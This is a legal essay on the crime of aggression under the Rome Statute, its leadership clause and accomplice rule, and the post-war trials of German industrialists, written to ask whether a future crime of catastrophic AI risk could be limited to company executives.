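# The Crime of Aggression and Its Leadership Clause as a Precedent for New International Crimes

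## The crime of aggression, the International Criminal Court and the leadership clause

A political or military leader commits the crime of aggression by planning, preparing, starting or carrying out a grave and unlawful use of armed force by one state against another. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try four crimes, and aggression is the only one that an ordinary person cannot commit. Its definition covers only people who can control or direct a state's political or military action, a restriction lawyers call the leadership clause.

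The leadership clause could serve as a model for other crimes. No international crime covers the creation of catastrophic risk through artificial intelligence. If states agreed on one, could they limit it to the executives who direct the training and release of the most capable models, and exclude engineers, contractors and investors, as they limited aggression to people who direct states? Answering this requires first understanding the clause's role in the definition of aggression and the court for which states wrote it.

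### The Court and how a case reaches it

States created the ICC by a 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute. The Court sits in The Hague and tries individuals for crimes committed on or after 1 July 2002. Article 25 of the treaty's consolidated text, the ICC's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (2021), limits the Court's jurisdiction to "natural persons", so neither companies nor states can be defendants. Judges may impose up to 30 years in prison, or a life sentence in exceptional cases. Under article 17, they must reject a case if a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. The Court has no police and, according to its public guide, the ICC's *The crimes*, depends on national authorities to arrest suspects and hand them over.

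Genocide, the first crime on the Court's list, is killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture and deportation committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. War crimes are serious breaches of the law of armed conflict, such as killing prisoners. The states that met in Rome in 1998 put aggression last on the list but postponed defining it and setting the conditions for trying it. A review conference in Kampala, Uganda, did both in 2010.

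Cases begin in three ways. A State Party (a state that has joined the Rome Statute) may refer a situation to the Prosecutor. The UN Security Council may do so under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. The Prosecutor may also act on their own initiative, but must then persuade a Pre-Trial Chamber of the Court's judges that there is a reasonable basis for an investigation.

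Unless the Security Council made the referral, the Court also needs a link to a consenting state. Under article 12, the crime must have taken place on the territory of a State Party or the accused must be a national of one, though a state outside the treaty may accept jurisdiction over a particular crime by declaration. Nationals of states that never joined can therefore be prosecuted for crimes committed on a State Party's territory or that of a state that has accepted jurisdiction. Russia has not joined, yet Vladimir Putin faces an ICC warrant over the deportation of children from occupied parts of Ukraine. The Security Council can dispense with both links, as it did for Darfur and Libya. The states at Kampala adopted a much narrower rule for aggression. Without a Security Council referral, the Court may not try a national of a non-member state, and further exemptions protect some members.

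Those exemptions matter because China, India, Russia, the United States and Israel have not joined the Court, according to Africanews's *ICC 'concerned' over withdrawal of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger* (2026). The Court had 125 members in early December 2026, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions* (2026), which also cited an Associated Press count of seven states that had announced their withdrawal over the past year.

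### Article 8 bis, element by element

Article 8 bis defines the crime of aggression ("bis", Latin for "twice", marks an article inserted after article 8). The ICC has not yet tried anyone under it, so lawyers rely on its wording, the drafting papers and commentary rather than on judgments. The most useful drafting paper comes from the ICC Assembly of States Parties, where member states meet. This *Non-paper by the Chairman on the Elements of Crimes* (2009), an informal text for negotiators, divides the crime into the points that a prosecutor would have to prove and explains each one. The Kampala conference kept this structure in the Elements it adopted a year later, but the paper's explanations are not binding.

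The crime begins with something a state does. Under article 8 bis a state commits an "act of aggression" when it turns armed force on another state's sovereignty, territory or political independence, or uses force in some other way that the UN Charter does not allow. The article then lists seven examples from a UN General Assembly resolution of 1974:

- invading, occupying or annexing territory;
- bombardment;
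- blockading ports or coasts;
- attacking another state's armed forces;
- keeping troops in a host country in breach of the terms on which it admitted them;
- lending territory to another state for its aggression against a third;
- sending armed bands or mercenaries to do any of this on a comparable scale.

The crime does not require a declaration of war. The negotiators also rejected a version that covered only full-scale war, according to *The Crime of Aggression* (2011), a guide to the Kampala text by a committee of the American Branch of the International Law Association. The guide stresses that an individual cannot commit this crime without state action. On its reading, a minister who planned an invasion that never took place would probably escape liability.

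The leadership clause depends on this element, because the accused must control or direct the state that used the force. Anyone applying the clause to a company would first have to replace the state with another body for the leader to direct, and the use of force with another wrongful act for that body to commit.

Not every act of aggression is a crime. Its character, gravity and scale must together make it a "manifest" breach of the UN Charter. The Kampala conference adopted an understanding, proposed by the United States as an observer, that a judge must weigh all three components and that no single one can suffice. The threshold excludes minor border skirmishes, which fail on gravity and scale, and uses of force whose legality is seriously open to argument, which fail on character. On the second ground, the American Branch of the International Law Association states flatly that the crime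 does not cover humanitarian intervention. That conclusion relies on the published opinions of lawyers from the German and British delegations. Article 8 bis does not mention humanitarian intervention, and a court could judge a particular operation differently.

*Parsing the elements of aggression* (2010), a legal blog post from the month after the conference, objected that the new definition turns every breach of the Charter's ban on force into an act of aggression that may lead to prosecution. The text does come close to making every such breach an act of aggression, but the objection gives too little weight to the threshold, which exists to separate the few acts that are crimes from the many that are not. The threshold also keeps state responsibility separate from individual criminal liability. A state may owe another state redress for an unlawful blockade even if no individual is criminally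 liable for it, and article 25(4) preserves the state's responsibility whatever happens to its leaders.

The individual's own conduct is the "planning, preparation, initiation or execution" of the act of aggression. The chairman's notes interpret these words as requiring a degree of causation, meaning that the accused's involvement must have contributed to what the state did, but they set no general test and leave the matter to the judges. The four terms are broad. In ordinary English, even a conscript who marches over the border is executing an invasion, but the next element, the leadership clause, excludes him from the crime.

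Under the leadership clause, the accused must be "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" the state's "political or military action". The word "effectively" suggests that real power counts for more than a title. Under a footnote to the Elements, several people may meet the test for the same act, and the chairman's notes give the example of two people who jointly decide on the act. It is harder to say how far down the hierarchy the test reaches and whether someone outside government can meet it. Tribunals after the Second World War tried industrialists for aggressive war under a looser standard.

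The last element is mental, and Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" for every crime unless the text provides otherwise. For aggression, the accused must have meant to plan, prepare, initiate or execute the act and known that he or she held a position of control. The accused must also have been aware of the facts that made the use of force inconsistent with the Charter, and of the facts that made the violation manifest. Examples of such facts in the notes include that the force was directed at another state, whether a Security Council resolution existed and what it contained, and whether the other side had attacked or was about to. Someone who knew that a few troops had crossed a border, but not how large the attack was, would not have known the facts that made the violation manifest.

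The prosecutor does not have to prove that the accused concluded that the war was illegal. In his notes, the chairman explained that if guilt required this knowledge, leaders would have reason to stay wilfully blind or to seek out disreputable legal advice. He also raised for discussion a lower standard, under which it would be enough that the accused should have known the facts, but the Kampala text still requires actual awareness. Drafters of a crime about risk would face that choice again, since a developer's executives may dispute whether the danger was ever a fact of which they could be aware.

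### What a private soldier can and cannot commit

Unlike the crime of aggression, war crimes have no leadership clause in the Rome Statute. Article 8 emphasises crimes that form part of a plan, a policy or a large-scale pattern, but it sets no minimum rank. Wilful killing of a prisoner, pillage and attacks on civilians are crimes whoever commits them. Obeying orders is a defence only if the soldier was legally bound to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

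Suppose a government sends its army across a border in plain breach of the Charter. A corporal who drives a lorry in the first column takes part in an act of aggression but commits no crime under the Statute by doing so. If he shoots a prisoner the next day, he commits a war crime. His commander may also be responsible under article 28 if the commander knew or should have known about the killing and failed to prevent or punish it. The head of government may be guilty of aggression even if every soldier obeys the law of war.

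### Accomplices and article 25(3 bis)

The definition in article 8 bis determines who can commit aggression as a principal, but on its own it would not determine who can be liable for helping. Article 25(3) sets out the forms of participation that apply across the Statute. A principal commits the crime alone, jointly with others, or through another person. Others are liable if they order, solicit or induce it, if they aid or abet it (which includes providing the means), or if they intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. A person may also be liable for an attempt. For genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, these provisions cover people far removed from the crime itself. For example, an arms dealer who supplies weapons for the purpose of facilitating a massacre can be guilty of it without having been there.

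Without adjustment, the provisions of article 25 might have extended liability for aggression to people the leadership clause excludes. Many legal systems accept that an outsider can be an accomplice to an offence that only an office-holder can commit as a principal, as when a private citizen helps an official to abuse an office. On that basis, a staff officer, a munitions supplier or a willing private soldier could have been liable for aiding and abetting a leader's war. The states at Kampala prevented this by adding article 25(3 bis), which provides that, for aggression, the provisions of article 25 "shall apply only to persons in a position effectively to exercise control" over the state's action or to direct it. An accomplice must therefore meet the same leadership test as a principal.

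The American Branch of the International Law Association presents the paragraph as further confirmation that the crime excludes ordinary soldiers. That may be its only effect for soldiers, but it does more for advisers, financiers and suppliers, because they are the people a prosecutor would most naturally charge with assistance. If a new crime modelled on aggression had a leadership clause only in its definition, a prosecutor could still argue that an engineer or a supplier of computing power is an accomplice. Drafters who wanted to exclude them would need a second clause of this kind.

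### Why only leaders

According to Hajdin's *The actus reus of the crime of aggression* (2021), it is generally accepted that only high-ranking agents of the state can be responsible for aggression, and that foot soldiers and followers should not be. The Rome Statute gives no reason for this limit, but the case for it is easy to state.

One argument for limiting the crime of aggression to leaders is that criminal law usually punishes people for their own choices, and only a handful of people choose to attack another state. A soldier does not decide whether his country goes to war, and his refusal to fight would seldom stop it. This is the strongest argument for the limit because it holds even for a soldier who knows the war is unlawful.

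Leaders' greater knowledge is a weaker reason for limiting the crime to them. The facts that the chairman's notes list, such as whether an attack by the other side was imminent, tend to be in intelligence reports that ministers read but privates never see, so most soldiers could honestly plead ignorance. But some invasions are so blatant that anyone with access to the news can recognise them as aggression. In other cases, a defence of mistake of fact would acquit ignorant soldiers without a blanket exemption. The argument also doesn't apply neatly to AI, because an engineer who runs the safety tests on a model may understand its dangers better than the chief executive who approves its release.

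The leadership clause also limits the number of people who can be charged. An invading army can have hundreds of thousands of members, and if taking part were a crime, all of them could be charged, along with many of the civilians who supplied them. A court with 18 judges could try almost none of them, and its prosecutor would have to choose among equally guilty people. Soldiers who were already criminals for invading would also have less to lose by breaking the laws of war.

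Only leaders can commit the crime of aggression, so prosecuting it depends heavily on being able to try them. Under article 27, heads of state and government are not exempt, and immunities under national or international law do not bar the Court from acting. That rule is now under pressure. The United States imposed sanctions on the Court as a whole on 9 October 2026, and Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026), a briefing for the annual meeting of member states, cites media reports that some governments had suggested exempting heads of state to satisfy Washington. An amendment would need the approval of two-thirds of the member states and then ratification. Infokava, citing the news site JusticeInfo, puts the earliest possible vote at December 2027. Such an exemption would remove the most obvious defendant in an aggression case, whereas generals and soldiers could still be tried for war crimes.

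## 1945–1949: business leaders on trial for aggressive war

Almost everything judges have said about how senior a person must be to commit aggression comes from trials that the Allies held between 1945 and 1949. Courts tried several dozen company directors and managers for aggressive war, and the only conviction was overturned on appeal. The reason matters to company executives today. Either the judges thought that business leaders could not commit the crime, or the prosecutors failed to prove that these particular ones had.

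### The charge at Nuremberg and Tokyo

Britain, the United States, France and the Soviet Union created the Nuremberg Tribunal by an agreement of 8 August 1945. Its Charter called the offence a "crime against peace" and defined it as planning, preparing, initiating or waging a war of aggression or a war in breach of treaties, or joining a common plan or conspiracy to do so. Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute keeps planning, preparation and initiation but replaces waging with "execution". The Charter had no leadership clause, but the four powers sent only "major war criminals" to the Tribunal.

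Prosecutors indicted 24 men. One killed himself in prison, and the judges ruled that the arms manufacturer Gustav Krupp was too ill to stand trial. The other 22 all faced count one, conspiracy, and 16 of them also faced count two, which covered the wars themselves. According to the UN Secretariat's *Historical Review of Developments relating to Aggression* (2003), the judges convicted twelve on these counts, eight on both and four on count two alone. They convicted a defendant of conspiracy only if he was close enough to Hitler to have known his plans or had attended one of four secret meetings where Hitler disclosed them.

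The four men convicted only on count two had less to do with the original decisions. No evidence showed that anyone had told Karl Dönitz, the submarine commander, of the plans for war, but the judges found him guilty of waging it because submarines were the principal part of the German fleet and he directed them. Walther Funk, the minister of economics and head of the central bank, did not originate the plans either, but worked on the economic preparations for attacking Poland and the Soviet Union, including a scheme to print rouble notes as occupation currency. His conviction established that economic work could be a crime against peace.

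Funk's predecessor, the banker Hjalmar Schacht, was acquitted. As president of the central bank and, until 1937, minister of economics, Schacht had financed rearmament with government loans and short-term notes, stockpiled raw materials and drawn up plans for industrial mobilisation. The judges called him a central figure in rearmament but held that rearmament was not in itself a crime. He was guilty only if he had carried it out as part of the plans for aggressive war, so the judges had to decide whether he knew of those plans. His knowledge of German finance put him in a good position to see what Hitler was arming for. But he had pressed for limits on arms spending from 1936, Hitler had dismissed him from the bank in 1939, and he had never belonged to the inner circle. The judges concluded that the prosecution had not proved his knowledge of the plans beyond reasonable doubt, and their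 reasoning did not depend on his being a banker.

The judges acquitted Albert Speer, the armaments minister from 1942, of waging aggressive war on different grounds. He took over arms production after all the wars had begun, and they held that his work had helped Germany fight only in the way that any other industry did. Because Speer was a minister and a personal confidant of Hitler, his acquittal made it hard to convict an ordinary manufacturer for similar work. The courts that later tried the directors of Krupp, IG Farben and Roechling all relied on his acquittal.

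The Tokyo tribunal, which General Douglas MacArthur set up in January 1946, used almost the same definition, adding only that a war could be criminal whether or not a state had declared it. Prosecutors accused 28 men of exploiting their official positions and personal influence to lead Japan into war, and 52 of the 55 counts concerned crimes against peace. Two defendants died during the trial and a third was unfit to continue. The judges convicted 24 of the remaining 25 of crimes against peace. None of the accused was an industrialist, so the trial offers little guidance on companies.

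### A law that named industrialists

In December 1945 the Allied Control Council, the joint governing body for occupied Germany, issued Law No. 10 for the trial of lesser defendants in each power's zone. The law adopted the Nuremberg definition of crimes against peace and added invasions. Its list of responsible persons included principals, accessories and, for crimes against peace, anyone who "held high position in the financial, industrial or economic life" of Germany or its allies.

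The United Nations survey reads that phrase as limiting the crime to people in high positions. Heller (2011), in *The Nuremberg Military Tribunals and the Origins of International Criminal Law*, disagrees and argues that the leadership requirement originated with the judges of the later trials. The wording supports him. High position is the last of six alternatives joined by "or", so it adds one way to be guilty and leaves the other five open to anyone. Taken literally, the phrase would even have made leading industrialists guilty because of their jobs alone. The prosecutors disclaimed that result, and the judges refused to convict on that basis. But the phrase shows that the drafters thought industrialists could be responsible for aggressive war.

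American tribunals held twelve trials under Control Council Law No. 10, and four of them included aggression charges: Krupp, IG Farben, High Command and Ministries. The French held a fifth trial with aggression charges in their own zone. Telford Taylor, the chief prosecutor at the American trials, had wondered in June 1945 whether crimes against peace were valid law.

### Krupp: dismissed before the defence began

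Gustav Krupp's illness had kept him out of the first trial, and he was still unfit when the Americans charged twelve officials of his family's steel and arms firm, including his son Alfried. The firm had produced weapons for Hitler on a huge scale. Prosecutors alleged that the twelve had helped to prepare and wage aggressive wars and had conspired to do so. When the prosecution finished its case, the defence asked the judges to dismiss these charges for lack of evidence, and they did so in April 1948.

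The tribunal took from the Nuremberg judgment a requirement that each defendant had actually known of the plans for at least one invasion or war. He did not need to have attended Hitler's secret meetings, since the Nuremberg judges had convicted Rudolf Hess, who attended none of them. On waging war, the tribunal reasoned that if Speer's activities did not qualify, these defendants' activities could not. But it said it was not holding that "industrialists, as such, could not under any circumstances be found guilty".

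Two of the judges gave their reasons separately. Judge Anderson found that none of the twelve defendants had any say in the policies that led to war or any control over its conduct. He did not think the firm's output of offensive weapons proved much, because a country may use such weapons in a justified war. But he accepted that a private citizen could be guilty if he was privy to plans for a war he knew to be aggressive and helped to carry them out.

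Judge Wilkins went further. He thought the firm under Gustav Krupp had played a vital part in preparing Germany for aggressive war, and he found the evidence that some defendants shared Gustav's knowledge "well nigh compelling". He agreed to the dismissal because none of the defendants had been senior enough. According to Heller, Wilkins would have been willing to treat Gustav as a leader. This is the closest any of these American judges came to finding that the head of a private company met the test, but the remark carries little legal weight because Gustav was not on trial and could not answer it.

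The prosecutors had tried to overcome the problem of seniority by alleging a separate "Krupp conspiracy". They argued that the firm had plotted since 1919 to rearm Germany for aggression, that its plot had merged with Hitler's when he came to power, and that managers who joined later had inherited responsibility for it. Only three of the twelve defendants had worked there in 1919, none of them in an important post. The tribunal rejected the theory. Anderson concluded that in 1919 the firm had only tried to preserve its capacity in case a future government wanted arms, and that this was too remote from any particular war to be criminal.

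### IG Farben: where the judges drew the line

Prosecutors charged 24 senior figures from the chemical company IG Farben, most of them members of its managing board, and 23 stood trial. They had supplied materials that were very important for rearmament and then for the war, and some also held government posts. The prosecution put 2,282 written exhibits into evidence, according to the official record in Legal Tools, an online archive of international criminal law. In July 1948 the judges acquitted all 23 of crimes against peace.

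The judges asked whether each defendant charged with preparing for war had known of Hitler's plan and helped it forward. Heller points out that this test did not require any particular rank. The judges acquitted the defendants on this charge because they were not satisfied that the men had known of the plan. Hitler had lied to the public about his aims, so the judges would not assume that a German industrialist had seen through him. The prosecution argued that the scale of rearmament must have revealed its purpose. The judges said this argument might have worked against military experts, but these men knew the chemical industry. The prosecution had not proved that they knew how far rearmament had gone overall or how strong the neighbouring armies were, and without knowing both they could not tell whether Germany had more arms than it needed for defence. The judges examined the four most senior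 defendants, Carl Krauch, Hermann Schmitz, Georg von Schnitzler and Fritz ter Meer, and found no proof of knowledge beyond reasonable doubt. They considered the evidence against the others weaker still.

On the charge of waging war, the judges based liability on a defendant's position. Most Germans had supported the war in some way, and the judges feared that a low threshold would make criminals of the private soldier, the farmer who grew more food and the housewife who saved fat for munitions. They also thought it unfair to expect a private citizen to decide in wartime, with little information, whether his own government was the aggressor. They therefore kept the threshold where they believed the Nuremberg judges had set it, which included the twelve convicted planners and leaders but excluded people like Speer. To convict the Farben directors, they said, they would have to "move the mark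 without finding a firm place in which to reset it".

One passage of the judgment comes close to excluding businessmen altogether. The judges observed that the defendants were "neither high public officials in the civil Government nor high military officers" and had taken part as followers. But the judges also wrote that people in the "political, military and industrial fields" could be liable if they were responsible for making and carrying out policy. Read together, the passages mean that an industrialist could be liable for making policy, but that these defendants had not done so.

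Heller calls that conclusion questionable. Von Schnitzler, who chaired IG Farben's commercial committee, had told prosecutors in sworn statements that the company was largely responsible for Hitler's foreign policy. The judges attributed these statements to mental confusion caused by the war and distrusted his willingness to cooperate. They gave them almost no weight, though it is hard to think of better evidence of a company's influence than a senior director's account. Courts do have reason to be wary of a defendant eager to help the prosecution.

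### Judge Hebert's reluctant agreement

Paul Hebert, one of the Farben judges, agreed with the acquittals on aggression but not with his colleagues' view of the facts. In a concurring opinion that he filed five months after the judgment, Hebert (1948) wrote that most of the defendants had gone far beyond normal business and that no one could condone what they had done. The contents list of the official trial volume, which PHDN reproduces, shows how he classified the company's part in rearmament. His headings include:

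- support for Hitler and the Nazi Party;
- cooperation with the Wehrmacht, the German armed forces;
- the Four Year Plan and the mobilisation of the economy for war;
- creating and equipping the Nazi military machine.

His working papers, which LSU Law has catalogued, record early payments to Hitler, financial aid to groups that were key to the annexation of Czechoslovakia, and links between company officials and war plans as far back as 1935. According to Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, a transcription of the official record, he concluded that the company "became integrated into the Nazi regime". He also rejected the directors' claim that the regime had forced them to act, because the company had been able to influence events many times when it saw an advantage in doing so.

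Hebert voted to acquit, although Heller, who read his private notes, reports that he planned to dissent until almost the day before the judgment and could not believe that men in such positions were ignorant of Hitler's intentions. He felt bound by the acquittals of Schacht and Speer, and he noted that the judges in the Krupp and Roechling trials had not convicted anyone of planning or preparing aggressive war. He thought the prosecution had proved that the directors helped to rearm Germany with reckless disregard of the consequences, but the Nuremberg judgment required knowledge. He found the case so close that he doubted whether justice had been done.

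Hebert also saw a difficulty in prosecuting the directors of any large company, because prosecutors had to prove what each director knew, and knowledge is scattered among the board, the plants and the sales offices. If one individual had known everything the company knew and had done everything it did, he wrote, an acquittal would have been extremely doubtful. He took a harder line on the charge of using slave labour, which had no leadership requirement. He dissented on that charge and, according to the LSU Law catalogue, argued that every member of the managing board was guilty, because the board had set the policy and all of them knew of it.

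### Roechling: convicted, then cleared

A court in the French zone convicted one industrialist of aggressive war. Prosecutors charged five directors of the Roechling iron and steel firm, then dropped the aggression charges against all but Hermann Roechling, the firm's head. On 30 June 1948 the General Tribunal found him guilty of waging aggressive war because he had forced the steel industry of occupied countries to serve Germany as a government plenipotentiary, pushed to increase output as president of the state-sponsored iron association, and advised deporting people from occupied countries to work or to fight against their own side. All of this went beyond running his own firm, and much of it depended on powers the state had given him.

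The Supreme Military Government Court of the French zone reversed the conviction on 25 January 1949. It held that Law No. 10 reached only the "principal originators" of crimes against peace. It therefore asked whether Roechling had intentionally collaborated with Hitler or Göring, to a sufficient degree, in preparing and waging the wars. It found no adequate proof that he had helped to rearm Germany in order to make an invasion possible. It also found that he had not played a leading part in waging war, having taken charge of the iron industry only long after the fighting began. His conferences with Göring and a June 1940 letter to Hitler did not change the result.

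This is the hardest of the business cases for anyone who wants to rely on the precedent against executives. Even a man with direct access to the leadership and public powers over an entire industry was not convicted, so the head of an ordinary supplier would have been even less likely to be. But the court based its decision on what he had done and intended, and did not rule that a steelmaker could not commit the crime.

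### High Command and the origin of "shape or influence"

The best-known formula from these trials comes from the High Command case, in which American prosecutors charged 14 senior German military officers with planning and waging wars against 14 countries. As commanders and staff officers, they had drawn up campaigns, prepared forces and carried out attacks on orders. One killed himself before the trial ended, and on 27 and 28 October 1948 the judges acquitted the other 13 of crimes against peace.

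The judges reasoned that war is a means of carrying out national policy, so the criminality of an aggressive war belongs to the people who make the policy. They set out what the prosecution had to prove:

1. The defendant actually knew that an aggressive war was intended, or that a war already under way was aggressive.
2. Once he knew, he was in a position to "shape or influence" the policy of starting or continuing it.
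3. He used that position to further the policy. If he did what he could to hinder it, he lacked criminal intent.

The High Command judges based liability on a person's power over policy, regardless of rank. They placed the boundary somewhere between the dictator and the common soldier, but no more exactly than that. They put the officers on trial below it, as instruments of the policy makers under military discipline. They also doubted that international law at that time treated officers below the policy level as criminals. Heller quotes Taylor's objection that the result was hard to reconcile with the first Nuremberg trial. The judges there had convicted Dönitz, whom Taylor described as a rear admiral in command of submarines, while the High Command judges acquitted Admiral Schniewind, who had been chief of the naval staff that originated the plan to invade Norway and Denmark.

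The High Command judgment came after the Krupp and Farben acquittals, so those industrialists were not acquitted for failing its "shape or influence" standard. That standard was also looser in one respect than the Farben judges' test. They had spoken of people responsible for making and executing policy, whereas under the High Command standard the power to influence policy was enough, provided the defendant then took a substantial part in the war. A director with regular access to ministers would have been at greater risk of conviction under it. He could also have been liable for staying silent, since the High Command judges said that someone at the policy level was criminally responsible if he learned that a war was aggressive and could have influenced the policy but failed to do so.

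In April 1949 the judges in the Ministries case, which concerned senior officials of the government and the Nazi Party, applied the same standard. They initially convicted five defendants of crimes against peace but later set aside two of the convictions, leaving those of Wilhelm Keppler, Hans Lammers and Paul Koerner, all state officials. Koerner, Göring's deputy for the Four Year Plan, argued that he had not held a policy-making position, but the judges found that his wide discretion had enabled him to shape policy. They assessed influence separately for each war, and found that the diplomat Ernst von Weizsäcker had been able to influence the invasion of Czechoslovakia but not those of Denmark and Norway. They also held that an official who protested within the government could avoid guilt even if his protest failed, and had no duty to warn the country that his own was about to attack.

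One defendant in that trial, Paul Pleiger, was an industrial manager who had built up the Hermann Göring Works, a state steel concern, and chaired the Reich Coal Association. The judges acquitted him of aggressive war because they saw no evidence that he knew of the plans for it or took part in them. They would not have needed to consider what he knew if industrial managers could not commit the crime. Lawyers still dispute how much these cases prove about private persons under today's narrower test, but the acquittals rested on what each businessman knew, did and had the power to decide.

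## How the leadership test was narrowed, and whether it still covers private persons

The negotiators who defined aggression for the Rome Statute dropped the High Command judges' "shape or influence" test, which could have covered a well-connected industrialist. Under the definition adopted at Kampala, the accused must be able to control or direct what a state does, and lawyers disagree about whether anyone outside government can meet that standard.

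### From "leader or organizer" to "control or direct"

The International Law Commission, a body of experts that drafts codes and treaties for the UN, started with a looser phrase. Its 1991 draft code covered anyone who planned, committed or ordered aggression "as a leader or organizer", and its *Draft Code of Crimes against the Peace and Security of Mankind* (1996) kept those words. Article 2 of the 1996 code set a common rule on how a person could be responsible for the code's four other crimes, and left aggression to a separate article. The phrase "leader or organizer" did not require a government post. According to Hajdin (2022), in *Responsibility of Private Individuals for Complicity in a War of Aggression*, the Commission accepted that private-sector leaders could be guilty if they had played a decisive role. States never turned the code into a treaty.

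The present wording began with the *Proposal for a definition of the crime of aggression*, which Germany submitted in February 1997 to the states preparing the Rome conference. Drafts from the negotiations described an individual "in a position of exercising control or capable of directing" a state's political or military action. One draft still had the phrase in square brackets, which usually means that negotiators have not agreed on it.

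After Rome, a working group took over the unfinished definition. Its coordinator's 2002 discussion paper, quoted in a later paper for the ICC Assembly of States Parties, already contained the final wording, "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct". The word "effectively" was new, but the drafters had kept the idea of a position. Both versions describe what a person is able to do, without mentioning what that person has caused.

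Several states wanted a wider clause, and some asked for "shape or influence". Their opponents thought it would cover far too many people in a democracy, according to a history of the negotiations quoted in Nerlich's *The Crime of Aggression and Modes of Liability* (2017). Members of parliament, party donors, lobbyists and columnists all influence whether a democracy goes to war, but few people would call them all its leaders.

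In September 2003, Cuba proposed covering people who controlled a state's "political, economic, or military actions" (Heller 2021, *Who Is Afraid of the Crime of Aggression?*). The word "economic" was dropped, but this is weak evidence of whether the clause covers private industrialists, because Cuba's wording still required control over the actions of a state. It would have fitted a central banker such as Schacht better than a manufacturer such as Krupp.

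From 2003 to 2009, states negotiated in the Special Working Group on the Crime of Aggression, which was open to members and non-members of the Court. The 2002 paper had described the accused's participation within the definition of the crime. The negotiators eventually chose to apply the Statute's ordinary rules on participation instead, which supporters argued would keep the four crimes consistent. But the ordinary rules cover accomplices of any rank. A footnote in a Chairman's paper, which the Group discussed in a report to the ICC Assembly of States Parties, suggested a new sub-paragraph restricting every form of participation to people who met the leadership test. The idea became article 25(3 bis).

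The Group held its last session in February 2009. The most important sentence on private persons in the drafting papers is in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Special Working Group on the Crime of Aggression* (2009), which records a view that the language was broad enough to include people who have effective control over a state's action but are not formally part of the government, "such as industrialists".

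Hajdin concludes from this that the drafters clearly understood the clause to reach beyond formal leaders, but the sentence does not support so strong a conclusion. In the same paragraph, the Group recorded "general agreement" on including article 25(3 bis), but on industrialists it recorded only that "the view was also expressed". At least one delegation held the view, and the paragraph mentions no objection. The view is also conditional on the industrialist having effective control over what the state does, and the Group did not explain how an industrialist could acquire such control.

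### What "control" and "direct" mean

The Rome Statute does not define "control" or "direct." Heller and Hajdin both borrow from the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary on state responsibility, specifically from a passage on when one state answers for a wrong that another commits. The Commission explained control as domination over the commission of the wrongful conduct, which requires more than oversight, let alone influence. Direction requires actually directing an operation, so incitement or suggestion is not enough.

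An adviser who persuades a president to attack, however important he is, has therefore influenced the state without controlling it, because the president could have ignored him. His importance would have mattered a great deal under the older standard, and in one post-war case the choice of test affected the verdict. Counsel for Ernst von Weizsäcker, the diplomat tried in the Ministries case, argued that the law required control. The judges rejected this argument and convicted him over the invasion of Bohemia and Moravia, although they accepted that "his part was not a controlling one". They later set the conviction aside on other grounds.

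Hajdin reads the Commission's definition as placing control between influence and absolute domination. Directing a state, he says, is close to absolute domination and also requires an active part in carrying out its policy. The Commission, however, described control itself as domination. Hajdin's intermediate standard for control is a reasonable proposal, because few leaders dominate a state absolutely, but the passage he cites gives it little support.

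Nerlich, a legal adviser at the ICC writing in a personal capacity, lowers the standard for a different reason. He argues that if control had to be complete, the crime would cover only dictators. It would exclude leaders in political systems that divide power between a president, a cabinet and a parliament, and arguably all of the Nuremberg defendants. He therefore treats control as effective if the person has "the power to shape political and military decision-making", and considers this consistent with the post-war cases.

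His premise is convincing, but his conclusion restores half of the formula that the negotiators avoided. A footnote to the Elements of Crimes offers a narrower solution by allowing several people to hold the necessary position for the same act. Ministers who decide on war together can share control without any of them having all of it. This deals with divided government without treating everyone who helps to shape a decision as a leader.

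### Controlling a policy and controlling a crime

The ICC also uses the word "control" to distinguish principals from accomplices. The judges developed this use in the case of Thomas Lubanga, the Congolese militia leader who became the first person the Court convicted. A principal controls the crime by carrying it out himself, by controlling the will of the people who do, or by performing an essential task in a joint plan, and anyone else who is guilty is an accomplice. As Nerlich puts it, a principal has the power to frustrate the crime.

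The leadership clause instead concerns control over the political or military action of a state. A person can have one kind of control without the other. In Hajdin's example, a bomber pilot controls the bombing of a town, since no bomb falls unless he releases it, but he fails the leadership test because he has no control over whether his country goes to war. Nerlich imagines a minister in the opposite position, who has power over the state's action in matters of war and peace but is only indirectly involved in planning or carrying out a particular attack. The minister passes the test but may be an accomplice rather than a principal.

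If the two kinds of control were the same, article 25(3 bis) would have almost no effect. Anyone senior enough to meet the leadership test would be a principal, so the Statute's rules on ordering, inducing and assisting would never apply to aggression. Nerlich cites the German scholar Kai Ambos, who expected roughly this and called the effect of the provision "virtually nil". Nerlich thinks this result is unreasonable, because states would hardly have made all the forms of participation applicable only to leave most of them unusable. This is a good argument for keeping the two kinds of control separate, but it doesn't settle whether the accomplices must also hold positions in the state.

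### Suppliers, bankers and foreign allies

Heller (2007), in *Retreat from Nuremberg*, criticised the draft clause while the Special Working Group was still meeting. The Group believed that the judgments of the post-war tribunals required the "control or direct" standard. Heller replied that the tribunals had rejected that standard in favour of "shape or influence". He added that they had assumed the crime could be committed by two groups who could not meet the new test: private economic actors, and officials of one state who are complicit in another state's aggression.

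On the argument that the clause excludes private persons, a banker or manufacturer can influence a war but does not dominate the state that wages it, so he cannot be a principal. Article 25(3 bis) then prevents a prosecutor from charging him as an accomplice. Heller would have objected less to the definition if accomplice liability had remained available, since aiding and abetting could have covered the people the definition left out.

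His claim that businessmen cannot meet the test has varied in strength. In the draft abstract on Opinio Juris' *New Version of Aggression Essay on SSRN* (2007), the two groups could "rarely if ever" satisfy it. In the published abstract, this became "never". By 2021 he found it difficult to imagine a modern case in which an economic actor could meet the test. The weaker versions are easier to defend because article 8 bis does not mention public office, so the exclusion is a prediction about how much power businessmen have, and unusual facts could prove it wrong.

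Carrie McDougall gives a fuller reason in her 2013 book on the crime, in a passage that Hajdin quotes. A typical industrialist may produce the weapons that make aggression possible, but making weapons is not an exercise of will that sets the state's political or military machinery in motion. She compares him with a religious leader who urges believers to fight, since preaching does not make that person a leader of the state. Ayatollah Khomeini was different because he held political as well as religious power in Iran. McDougall requires real political or military leadership, and supplying the state with something it needs does not amount to that. She accepts that the power may be informal, so a private person is not excluded as such.

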